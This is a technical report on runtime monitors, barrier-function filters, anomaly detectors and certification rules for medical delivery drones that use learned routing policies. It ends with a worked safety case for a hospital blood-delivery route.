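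4. **Switch.** When the battery reaches 340 seconds, the switch disconnects the learned policy and connects the recovery function, a hand-written program that flies to the other site and lands.
5. **Return control.** If the ambulance leaves 30 seconds later, the drone is only 240 metres away and can be back in ten seconds with the wind behind it. The monitor can then give control back to the policy.

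Step 5 needs a delay, such as waiting until the pad has been clear for ten seconds. Otherwise control could switch back and forth, which engineers call chattering. ASTM also distinguishes the threshold at which the monitor acts from the limit the drone must never cross, which here is running out of battery in the air. The gap between them must be large enough to allow for every delay, from reading the sensors to completing the recovery.

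The permitted wait depends heavily on the wind that the monitor assumes:

| Assumed headwind | Flight to the other site | Longest wait at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 125 s | 265 s |
| 8 m/s | 250 s | 140 s |
| 10 m/s | 333 s | 57 s |
| 12 m/s | 500 s | None, because the site is already out of reach |

If the monitor ignores the wind, the drone waits 265 seconds and then runs out of battery 280 metres short of the site. If the monitor instead allows for a wind of 10 metres per second as a precaution, and the ambulance leaves after 90 seconds, the drone has already left with the blood by then.

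The last row illustrates what ASTM calls coverage. The policy may fly only in conditions where the monitor can detect a problem and a recovery function can deal with it. In a 12-metre-per-second wind, the monitor would detect the problem but could do nothing about it. The operator would have to add a closer landing site or keep the drone from reaching that point in such a wind.

Nagarajan and colleagues explain that the trusted parts must meet the development standard that the function they guard would otherwise have needed. If a routing error could kill someone, the monitor must meet the standard for life-threatening failures, but the learned policy need not. A team could retrain the policy without changing the monitor, and the outer limits would stay the same. However, the new policy might approach those limits more often, so the team would still have to measure how often the monitor takes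 over.

### Blocked actions, geofences and barrier functions

The simplest monitor removes forbidden actions from a list. In the CEDA tests, the central program did this with moves into obstacles. The method suits policies that choose among a few moves, provided at least one safe move always remains.

A control barrier function suits policies that output a continuous command, such as a speed. Engineers define a quantity h that is positive or zero whenever the drone is safe, then require

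dh/dt ≥ −α × h

The maximum speed at which the drone may approach the limit falls as it gets closer and reaches zero at h = 0. A filter checks each command from the policy and replaces any that violates the inequality with the closest command that satisfies it.

For a geofence, let h be the distance to the boundary in metres. A drone heading straight for the boundary at speed u reduces h at the rate u, so the rule becomes u ≤ α × h. If α is 0.5 per second, the drone may fly at 16 metres per second until it is 32 metres away, and must slow to 10 metres per second by the time it is 20 metres away.

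A real drone may be unable to slow down that fast. At 32 metres from the boundary, the rule requires a deceleration of α × u = 8 metres per second squared, but an M2 limited to a 20-degree tilt can reach only about 3.6 in level flight. Setting α to 0.2 reduces the required deceleration to 3.2, but the filter then begins to slow the drone 80 metres from the boundary. On the Zurich route, where the boundary was 100 metres from the planned path, a policy could fly the drone towards it at full speed for only the first 20 metres.

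Acceleration limits can leave a drone with no permitted command that satisfies the safety rule. *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits* (2026) addresses this problem. Newer filters are designed to act early enough to avoid it. *Escape-Aware Control Barrier Functions for Quadrotor Safety under Body-Rate Limits* (2026) presents simulations of a filter that allows for the time a drone takes to tilt, a 0.1-second control delay, and gusts that accelerate the drone by up to 1.5 metres per second squared.

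Real-flight tests of these filters have been few and small. *Safety-Critical Quadrotor Navigation Using Fourth-Order Control Barrier Functions* (2026) reports three flights among nine obstacles. Even if all three were free of collisions, the true failure rate could be as high as 63%. In *Neural Barriers* (2026), a 38-gram drone flew in fan-generated wind of 7.62 metres per second while a network learned the wind's force from the last minute of flight. *LBA-CBF* (2026) describes a filter for the same model of drone. The filter compares the drone's recent motion with 250,000 possible combinations of sideways forces, from wind or a swinging load. All three studies used external cameras to supply the drone's position, so none tested how the filter performs when that position is wrong.

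### Detecting unfamiliar behaviour

Engineers can write down the limits described so far. Other monitors check for signs that the drone is in a situation unlike those in its records.

*When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety* (Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues, 2025) tested such a monitor, called Superialist, on simulated flights past obstacles. The monitor uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then reconstructs it. It was trained on five-second stretches of heading commands from trouble-free flights. When the drone hesitates or keeps turning, the reconstruction is poor and the monitor raises an alarm. On average, the first alarm came 42 to 50 seconds before the drone got within a metre of an obstacle.

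In *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones*, Tan, Minn and colleagues (2025) combined 44 rules, such as the normal range of throttle during take-off, with five statistical models. *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026) describes a detector for damaged propeller blades.

| Monitor | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Superialist, first test set | 12 of 25 unsafe flights (48%) | 17 of 164 safe flights (10%) |
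| Superialist, second test set | 18 of 138 unsafe flights (13%) | 42 of 404 safe flights (10%) |
| Rules and models, strong wind | 1–3% of log entries | 2.3% of log entries |
| Rules and models, weakened motor | 32% of log entries | 2.3% of log entries |
| Blade detector, less sensitive setting | 20% | 20% |
| Blade detector, more sensitive setting | 5% | 69% |

Better software alone would not remove all of Superialist's misses. People who examined the 25 unsafe flights in the first set found that in 9 of them the drone steered into danger without hesitation. A learned router could fail the same way by treating an unfamiliar wind pattern as a familiar one.

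Tan, Minn and colleagues suggest ignoring isolated alarms, because most of the false alarms they recorded lasted for a single log entry. But each check took about 1.3 seconds on a small onboard computer, so waiting for three alarms in a row would take almost four seconds. That delay is acceptable when a battery is draining slowly, but not when a motor has failed. A drone that loses all power at 84 metres, the M2's planned flying height in the United States, hits the ground in about 4.1 seconds if its parachute does not open.

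The blade detector's false alarms would matter less before take-off. A technician can inspect a propeller in a minute or so, whereas an alarm in flight may prevent the delivery.

### When the monitor makes things worse

Unsafe flights are far rarer in a working service than in these tests, so nearly all alarms would be false. If one flight in 10,000 were heading for a crash (an invented rate) and the service made 3,000 flights a day, the monitor would catch about one such flight every four days and raise about 310 false alarms a day. These figures use the miss and false-alarm rates from Superialist's second test set. Those test flights were designed to be difficult, so ordinary flights would probably trigger fewer false alarms, but most alarms would still be false.

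A false alarm can also cause a crash if the backup is dangerous. Let p be the share of flights that would crash without the monitor, D the share of those it saves, F the false-alarm rate and B the chance that the backup crashes an otherwise healthy drone. The monitor prevents more crashes than it causes only if

p × D > F × B

With the figures above, B must be below about one in 1,200. An unplanned landing in a street might well be riskier than that. When the M2's parachutes deployed over Zurich in 2019, one of the two ropes broke. A monitor with many false alarms should therefore start with a mild response, such as slowing the drone or alerting the supervisor, and only checks that are rarely wrong should trigger an emergency landing.

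The mathematical guarantee also depends on the assumed wind. In the ambulance example, the drone leaves the clinic with 340 seconds of battery. If the headwind rises from 8 to 10 metres per second, the drone reaches the backup site with seven seconds left to land instead of 90. At 12 metres per second, it comes down 640 metres short, even though the monitor worked as designed. An assessor should therefore check how often the wind exceeds the assumed limit along the route to the backup site, including at flying height.

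A sensor fault can cause both the monitor and the recovery function to fail. If a spoofed GPS signal puts the drone 30 metres from its true position, a geofence check will calculate its distance to the boundary from the wrong place, and the recovery function will aim for a point 30 metres from the real landing site. ASTM's input manager is supposed to catch bad data, but comparing two GPS receivers would not help if both receive the same false signal. The input manager therefore needs a position source other than GPS, and at least one recovery function should work without position data.

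Even when everything works, the patient may go without blood. In the ambulance example, the monitor has done what it was designed to do once the drone lands at the other site, 2 kilometres from the clinic. ASTM suggests that a monitor with several recovery functions could choose the one with the lowest risk, and for a medical drone that risk should include the risk to the patient. The monitor should also alert the clinic when it switches to a recovery function, rather than when the drone lands, so that a driver could set off at least four minutes sooner.

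## What regulators and operators accept as evidence

Aviation authorities approve delivery drones mainly on the basis of test flights, operating limits and the operator's procedures. They have also published guidance on trained software, but the most detailed documents do not cover reinforcement learning.

### Certificates and exemptions in the United States

A US company paid to fly other people's goods beyond visual line of sight has usually needed an air carrier certificate, the kind of licence a small charter airline holds. The certificate covers the company's managers, manuals, training and maintenance. Many airline rules assume a crew on board, so the company also applies for exemptions from those a drone cannot meet. For example, a helicopter flying under visual rules must carry 20 minutes of reserve fuel, but a loaded Matternet M2 can fly for less than 16 minutes in total. When the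 FAA grants an exemption, it replaces the rule with conditions for that operator and drone.

The FAA can also approve the drone's design by issuing a type certificate. The FAA's *Certification for Advanced Operations Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* describes a "durability and reliability" process, in which the manufacturer shows through testing that the whole drone is reliable, controllable and safe. The FAA published its final criteria for certifying the M2 in February 2022, and the drone received its certificate later that year. Aerospace America calls the certificate the first of its kind for a non-military drone.

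The manufacturer first describes where, how and in what weather customers will fly the drone. The test flights must cover those conditions, including the worst combinations of wind, weight and temperature, without any loss of flight, control or containment. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2022) for the Percepto System 2.4, an inspection drone, defines "loss of flight" as failing to complete a flight as planned, which includes a parachute descent that ends outside the operator's recovery zone. Under this definition, the M2's descent into Lake Zurich would have been a loss of flight.

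The manufacturer also has to test how failures affect the drone. For Flirtey's F4.5 delivery drone, the FAA (2022) lists failures of the propulsion, command link, GPS and control station, among others. Each test takes place during the most critical phase of flight, with the pilot supervising as many drones as the approval would allow. The FAA's *Airworthiness Criteria* (2020), a draft for the M2, also required a test showing that the pilot could regain control after losing the command link.

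The criteria do not set one number of flight hours for every drone. The FAA originally planned to base the testing on how many people live under the drone's routes, but the final criteria base it on the limits of the drone's intended operating environment. The rule of three gives the failure rate that a clean run can rule out with 95% confidence:

| Flight hours without a failure | Failure rate is below | With six-minute flights |
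|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1 in 50 hours | 1 in 500 flights |
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 hours | 1 in 3,330 flights |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 hours | 1 in 10,000 flights |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 hours | 1 in 100,000 flights |

Some unreliable drones will, by luck, pass a test that requires 1,000 hours without a failure. A drone that fails once every 500 hours on average has a 14% chance of passing.

The FAA relies on the same flights to test the software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) suggested requiring a structured development process for the Percepto drone's critical software, but the FAA declined because it wanted to evaluate the drone as a whole. Its criteria do require testing any software that affects safety and keeping records that identify each version. A learned router could therefore pass without anyone examining its reward function or its training simulator. That would be a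 poor basis for approval, because the test flights may never include the conditions in which the router fails.

### The proposed rule for routine BVLOS flight

The FAA proposed a rule, Part 108, in August 2025 to replace most case-by-case permissions. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July and was still there on 3 December 2026. The legal deadline was 7 December. The final text may differ from the proposal described here.

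Under the proposal, drones would not need traditional airworthiness certificates. Manufacturers would test their drones against industry standards that the FAA had accepted, set operating limits and declare that each design complied. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* lists the main requirements:

| Subject | What the proposal asks for |
|---|---|
| Testing | Development tests, then at least 150 flight hours |
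| Power and propulsion | No loss of flight or control after a single power-system malfunction or a loss of propulsion power |
| Weather | The drone can identify and avoid conditions it was not designed for |
| Software | It works properly and dependably |
| Flight data | The manufacturer keeps it for at least two years |

A drone that fails once every 150 hours on average would have a 37% chance of passing a 150-hour test. The propulsion requirement is stricter and resembles what the Swiss investigators recommended after the Zurich crashes. A four-rotor drone like the M2 would have difficulty meeting it.

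The weather requirement also affects routing, because a drone would need a forecast or measurements from further along its route to avoid strong wind.

To deal with lost links, operators would need reliable communications and a set procedure, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Autonomy Global's *Clear Words, Safer Skies* notes that the proposal requires "adequate" communications coverage without defining it. In Benidorm, about 8% of 5G measurements at 60 metres showed a potential outage, and an operator could not tell from the proposal whether that would be acceptable.

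Pilot Institute's summary includes no separate requirements for machine-learned software. A trained route planner would have to work "properly and dependably" like any other program. Unless the industry standards add such a requirement, nobody would have to show that its training covered the weather on its routes.

Under the FAA's proposed rules for drone flights beyond visual line of sight, an operator would need an operating certificate, rather than a simpler permit, to fly within half a mile of a group of 100 people. This would include flights near most hospitals. Certificate holders would need a safety management system, an FAA-accepted training programme and validation testing, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025).

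The proposal would also change the right-of-way rules so that, in some places, a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position would have to yield to a delivery drone. An ambulance helicopter landing at a hospital heliport would keep priority, but one landing beside a rural road might lose it if its transmitter had failed.

### Are the rules too slow or too weak?

Industry groups say that the present system holds back useful services. AUVSI, the drone industry's trade association, blames a patchwork of waivers and exemptions in *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*. FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal* reports that only about 240 operators had BVLOS permissions. Some companies think the proposal would still be too slow. According to DLA Piper (2025), they complain that approving each flying area separately would amount to another waiver system, and that operators with good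 safety records have no clear way to transfer their permissions. Delay can also harm patients, because a hospital that waits a year for approval to use medical drones has to keep moving emergency blood by road.

Pilots and business aviation groups think the proposal asks too little. The National Business Aviation Association wants to keep the current airworthiness process, which it credits with helping to make flying very safe, and says the FAA would need a good reason to drop it. Ernst, in *The Fine Print of Part 108*, objects to manufacturers declaring their own compliance. FLYING reports that the FAA received more than a million comments and that pilots were worried about lighter training and oversight for drone operators. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found gaps in the FAA's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft will communicate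 and avoid each other.

The critics are right that 150 hours is too little evidence for a large fleet over a city. But slow paperwork does not produce flight evidence, and design review missed the flaw in the M2's parachute attachment. A better rule would let operators start quickly over thinly populated land, then allow larger fleets and flights over more people as operators log more hours without a serious failure. The proposal does restrict permits by fleet size and population, but its 150-hour test stays the same for larger fleets and populations.

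### SORA for a hospital route over a town

European and British regulators use SORA, the method on which the Swiss regulator based its approval of the M2. JARUS, a group of national aviation authorities, published version 2.5 in 2024. The UK introduced its own version in April 2025, and EASA adopted version 2.5 later that year.

Suppose a drone 1.3 metres across, with a top speed of 30 metres per second, carries blood between two hospitals 5.8 kilometres apart. It flies at 84 metres over a town with 3,000 people per square kilometre. The operator works through ten steps:

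| Step | What the operator considers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Description | Route, drone, crew and limits | The operation above |
| 2. Initial ground risk | Drone's size and speed, people below | Class 6 |
| 3. Ground mitigations | Most people are indoors (−1), proven parachute (−1) | Class 4 |
| 4. Initial air risk | Low flight over a town in uncontrolled airspace | ARC-c, the second-highest of four classes |
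| 5. Air mitigations | Evidence that few aircraft fly there | ARC-b, if the regulator agrees |
| 6. Collision avoidance | Equipment and procedures for avoiding aircraft | Low performance level for ARC-b |
| 7. Assurance level (SAIL) | Ground and air risk combined, from I to VI | III, or IV if the air risk stays at ARC-c |
| 8. Containment | People near the route if the drone strays | Stricter if large crowds gather nearby |
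| 9. Safety objectives | 17 objectives, including maintenance, links and weather | Stricter evidence at higher levels |
| 10. Safety portfolio | All the evidence together | Submitted to the regulator |

The target is no more than one death on the ground per million flight hours. Level III corresponds to losing control of the operation at most once in 1,000 flight hours, and level IV to once in 10,000. Suppose a falling drone endangers everyone within 50 square metres (an invented figure), and that shelter and the parachute each cut the risk by a factor of ten:

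people in the area: 0.003 × 50 = 0.15

deaths per crash: 0.15 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0015

level III: 0.0015 ÷ 1,000 = 1.5 deaths per million hours

level IV: 0.0015 ÷ 10,000 = 0.15 deaths per million hours

SORA works in factors of ten, so 1.5 is close to the target. Without a working parachute, the level III figure would be 15, so the operator has to show that the parachute works across the failures it is meant to handle.

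If the air risk stays at ARC-c, the parachute does not change the assurance level. Ground classes 4 and 5 both lead to level IV, so the operator would have to meet the same objectives with or without the parachute, though it would still protect people in the town.

The evidence required for each safety objective depends on the assurance level. For some objectives, the operator only has to declare that it complies. Others require supporting evidence, and the strictest require a check by an independent body. In the EU, a level IV operation also requires EASA to verify the drone's design.

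SORA accepts simulation as supporting evidence if the operator can justify that the simulator is valid for the purpose. CEDA's simulation with real autopilot software would not be enough to show that a drone stays in its corridor in gusts, because its simulated wind drained the battery without pushing the drone.

Containment is the step that most directly affects a learned router. The operator defines the space the drone may use, adds a buffer on the ground and looks at who lives beyond it. A simple rule makes the buffer as wide as the drone's flight height, which is 84 metres here. The assessment extends to the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, about 5.4 kilometres. At the stricter containment levels, software whose error could carry the drone beyond the buffer has to follow a recognised development standard. Meeting such a standard would be difficult with a neural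 network, so the operator would probably rely on a conventional geofence that can override it.

SORA covers harm to people on the ground and in other aircraft but sets no target for harm to the patient. A drone could meet SORA's numerical target without ever flying, so a hospital has to set its own limits on late, spoiled and refused deliveries.

### Why trained software does not fit the usual standards

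Under DO-178C, the main software standard for crewed aircraft, developers trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each piece of code back to a requirement. This is easy for a rule such as "divert when the battery falls to 30%". But a neural network's code is mostly a short program that multiplies and adds numbers. The network's behaviour depends on perhaps millions of trained values, and developers can't trace each value to a requirement.

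Testing every line and branch of the code does not help much either. Suppose training had produced 3a + 3b instead of 2a + 2b in the earlier network that shifts a drone upwind. Tests with crosswinds of −1 and 1 metre per second would run every line and both sides of each branch, and the drone would shift 3 metres each time, well inside the 10-metre limit. At 4 metres per second, however, the network would shift the drone 12 metres, out of its corridor.

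EASA calls its alternative learning assurance. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, it asks developers to define the conditions in which the system will operate, then show that the data cover them. It also asks them to keep separate data for testing, check how well the trained model handles new cases, and confirm that the version installed in the aircraft behaves like the one they tested. These demands are sensible and address the example above, because a developer would have to show that the data included crosswinds of 4 metres per second.

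The paper's guidance is harder to apply to a router trained by reinforcement learning. It covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns in unlabelled data, but leaves reinforcement learning for later guidance. A router trained by reinforcement learning has no fixed set of examples, because its own choices determine which situations it encounters in the simulator. An assessor would have to examine the simulator and the reward as well as the data.

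Other bodies are working on the same problem:

- **EASA's 2025 proposal.** In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, on AI trustworthiness, and took comments until February 2026. It would turn much of the concept paper into detailed specifications for systems that assist people or work with them, and it also concentrates on supervised and unsupervised learning.
- **The FAA's roadmap.** The FAA published its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It separates AI that is fixed before use from AI that keeps learning in service, and recommends starting with lower-risk uses. It is a plan of work and places no requirements on manufacturers.
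- **The joint industry standard.** SAE International and EUROCAE, which write technical standards for aviation, have been developing ARP6983/ED-324 for aircraft products that contain machine learning. It was still a draft in 2025, and its first edition is meant for supervised models that do not change in service.

A manufacturer seeking approval for a learned router today would have an easier case if its safety argument did not depend on the router. It could ask the regulator to approve a conventional monitor and treat the router as untrusted, as the ASTM standard for runtime monitors allows.

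### What operators check before and after a release

Operators publish little about how they release new software. The clearest known example is Zipline's acoustic detection system, which at first ran without any control over the drone.

A learned router could start in the same way, by recording the routes it would choose while the existing planner flies the drone. If its routes differed from the planner's on 200 of 10,000 flights, engineers could review those 200 before letting the router fly. They would still not know what would have happened on the routes that were not flown. The router could then fly a few drones over thinly populated land in light wind, and later more drones in harder conditions.

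Each stage has to be long enough to reveal a problem. Suppose the onboard monitor takes over from the old router on two flights in 1,000, and a new version doubles that rate. In 1,000 flights, the new version would cause about four takeovers, but the old one would cause four or more about 14% of the time by chance. In 10,000 flights, the new version would cause about 40 takeovers and the old one about 20, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. Zipline makes 10,000 deliveries in under four days, whereas a hospital service with 20 flights a day would need 500 days.

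Go/no-go rules determine whether a flight can leave. The wind threshold has to be set for the height at which staff measure the wind. If wind strengthens with height as in the earlier example, the M2's limit of 8 metres per second at 84 metres corresponds to only 5.9 metres per second on a 10-metre mast. The FAA's criteria for the Percepto drone require a design that prevents take-off when the signal link is inadequate, but the manufacturer defines and tests the threshold. A learned router also needs a no-go rule for missing data. If it depends on a wind feed as heavily as CEDA did, the drone should stay on the ground when the feed stops.

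After retraining, the operator should treat the network as a new version even if the code has not changed. The operator should store the trained values, the reward and the simulator version together so that investigators can reproduce a decision later. The operator should also run the new version through a fixed set of tests that includes every past failure, missing inputs and delayed commands. If the drone has a type certificate, retraining may also change the approved design, in which case the manufacturer would have to agree with the FAA on how much to retest.

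Incident reports show whether those checks worked. Under the Part 108 proposal, operators would report flight totals every month and certain events within ten days, according to Pilot Institute. That would be much better than press releases that count only injuries. For a learned router, the reports should also include monitor takeovers, needless landings and refused deliveries, because these can increase long before anyone is hurt.

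### A worked safety case

Suppose the operator of the hospital route wants to use a learned router. Its safety case makes this claim:

*Router version 7 may choose routes between the two hospitals in winds of up to 8 metres per second. The service will have no more than one crash per 10,000 flight hours, and at least 95% of emergency blood orders will arrive within 60 minutes.*

At six minutes per flight, the crash limit is one in 100,000 flights. The operator allows half of that for the hardware and autopilot and half for the router, so the router may cause at most one crash in 200,000 flights. The case then has five parts:

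| Part of the claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Motors, power and autopilot are reliable enough | Flight record of the same drone and software | Failures with a shared cause |
| The drone stays in its corridor | Tested geofence that overrules the router | False GPS position |
| The drone can always reach a landing site | Battery monitor, power measured at several airspeeds | Wind stronger than the monitor assumes |
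| A lost link does not endanger anyone | Tests with the link cut at each stage of the route | Several drones losing contact together |
| Blood arrives on time | Service records that include refused orders | Storms and seasons not yet recorded |

The delivery claim is the easiest to test. By the rule of three, 60 consecutive emergency orders without a late delivery would support the 95% figure under the conditions on those days. Refused orders have to count as failures, or the router could meet the target by rejecting every difficult flight.

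The case is weakest at the third part. Suppose the battery monitor takes over on one flight in 500 and sends the drone to the nearest landing site. If strong wind keeps the drone from reaching the site on one takeover in 100, the service will have a crash every 50,000 flights, four times the router's allowance. The true figure could easily be worse, because strong wind is one of the main reasons the monitor takes over. At one in 10, there would be a crash every 5,000 flights.

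To stay within its allowance, the drone must fail on fewer than one takeover in 400. Demonstrating that would require 1,200 successful takeovers in a row. Collecting them would take 600,000 ordinary flights, or 82 years at 20 flights a day.

The operator can speed this up by deliberately triggering takeovers over an empty field, in wind close to the limit. At 20 takeovers a day, 1,200 would take 60 days with suitable wind. But wind behaves differently between buildings, so the operator would also have to measure it on the route to each landing site in the town. Until it has those measurements, it should set a lower wind limit for take-off or add closer landing sites. A lower limit would mean refusing more orders for blood, so closer sites are the better choice where the town has room for them.
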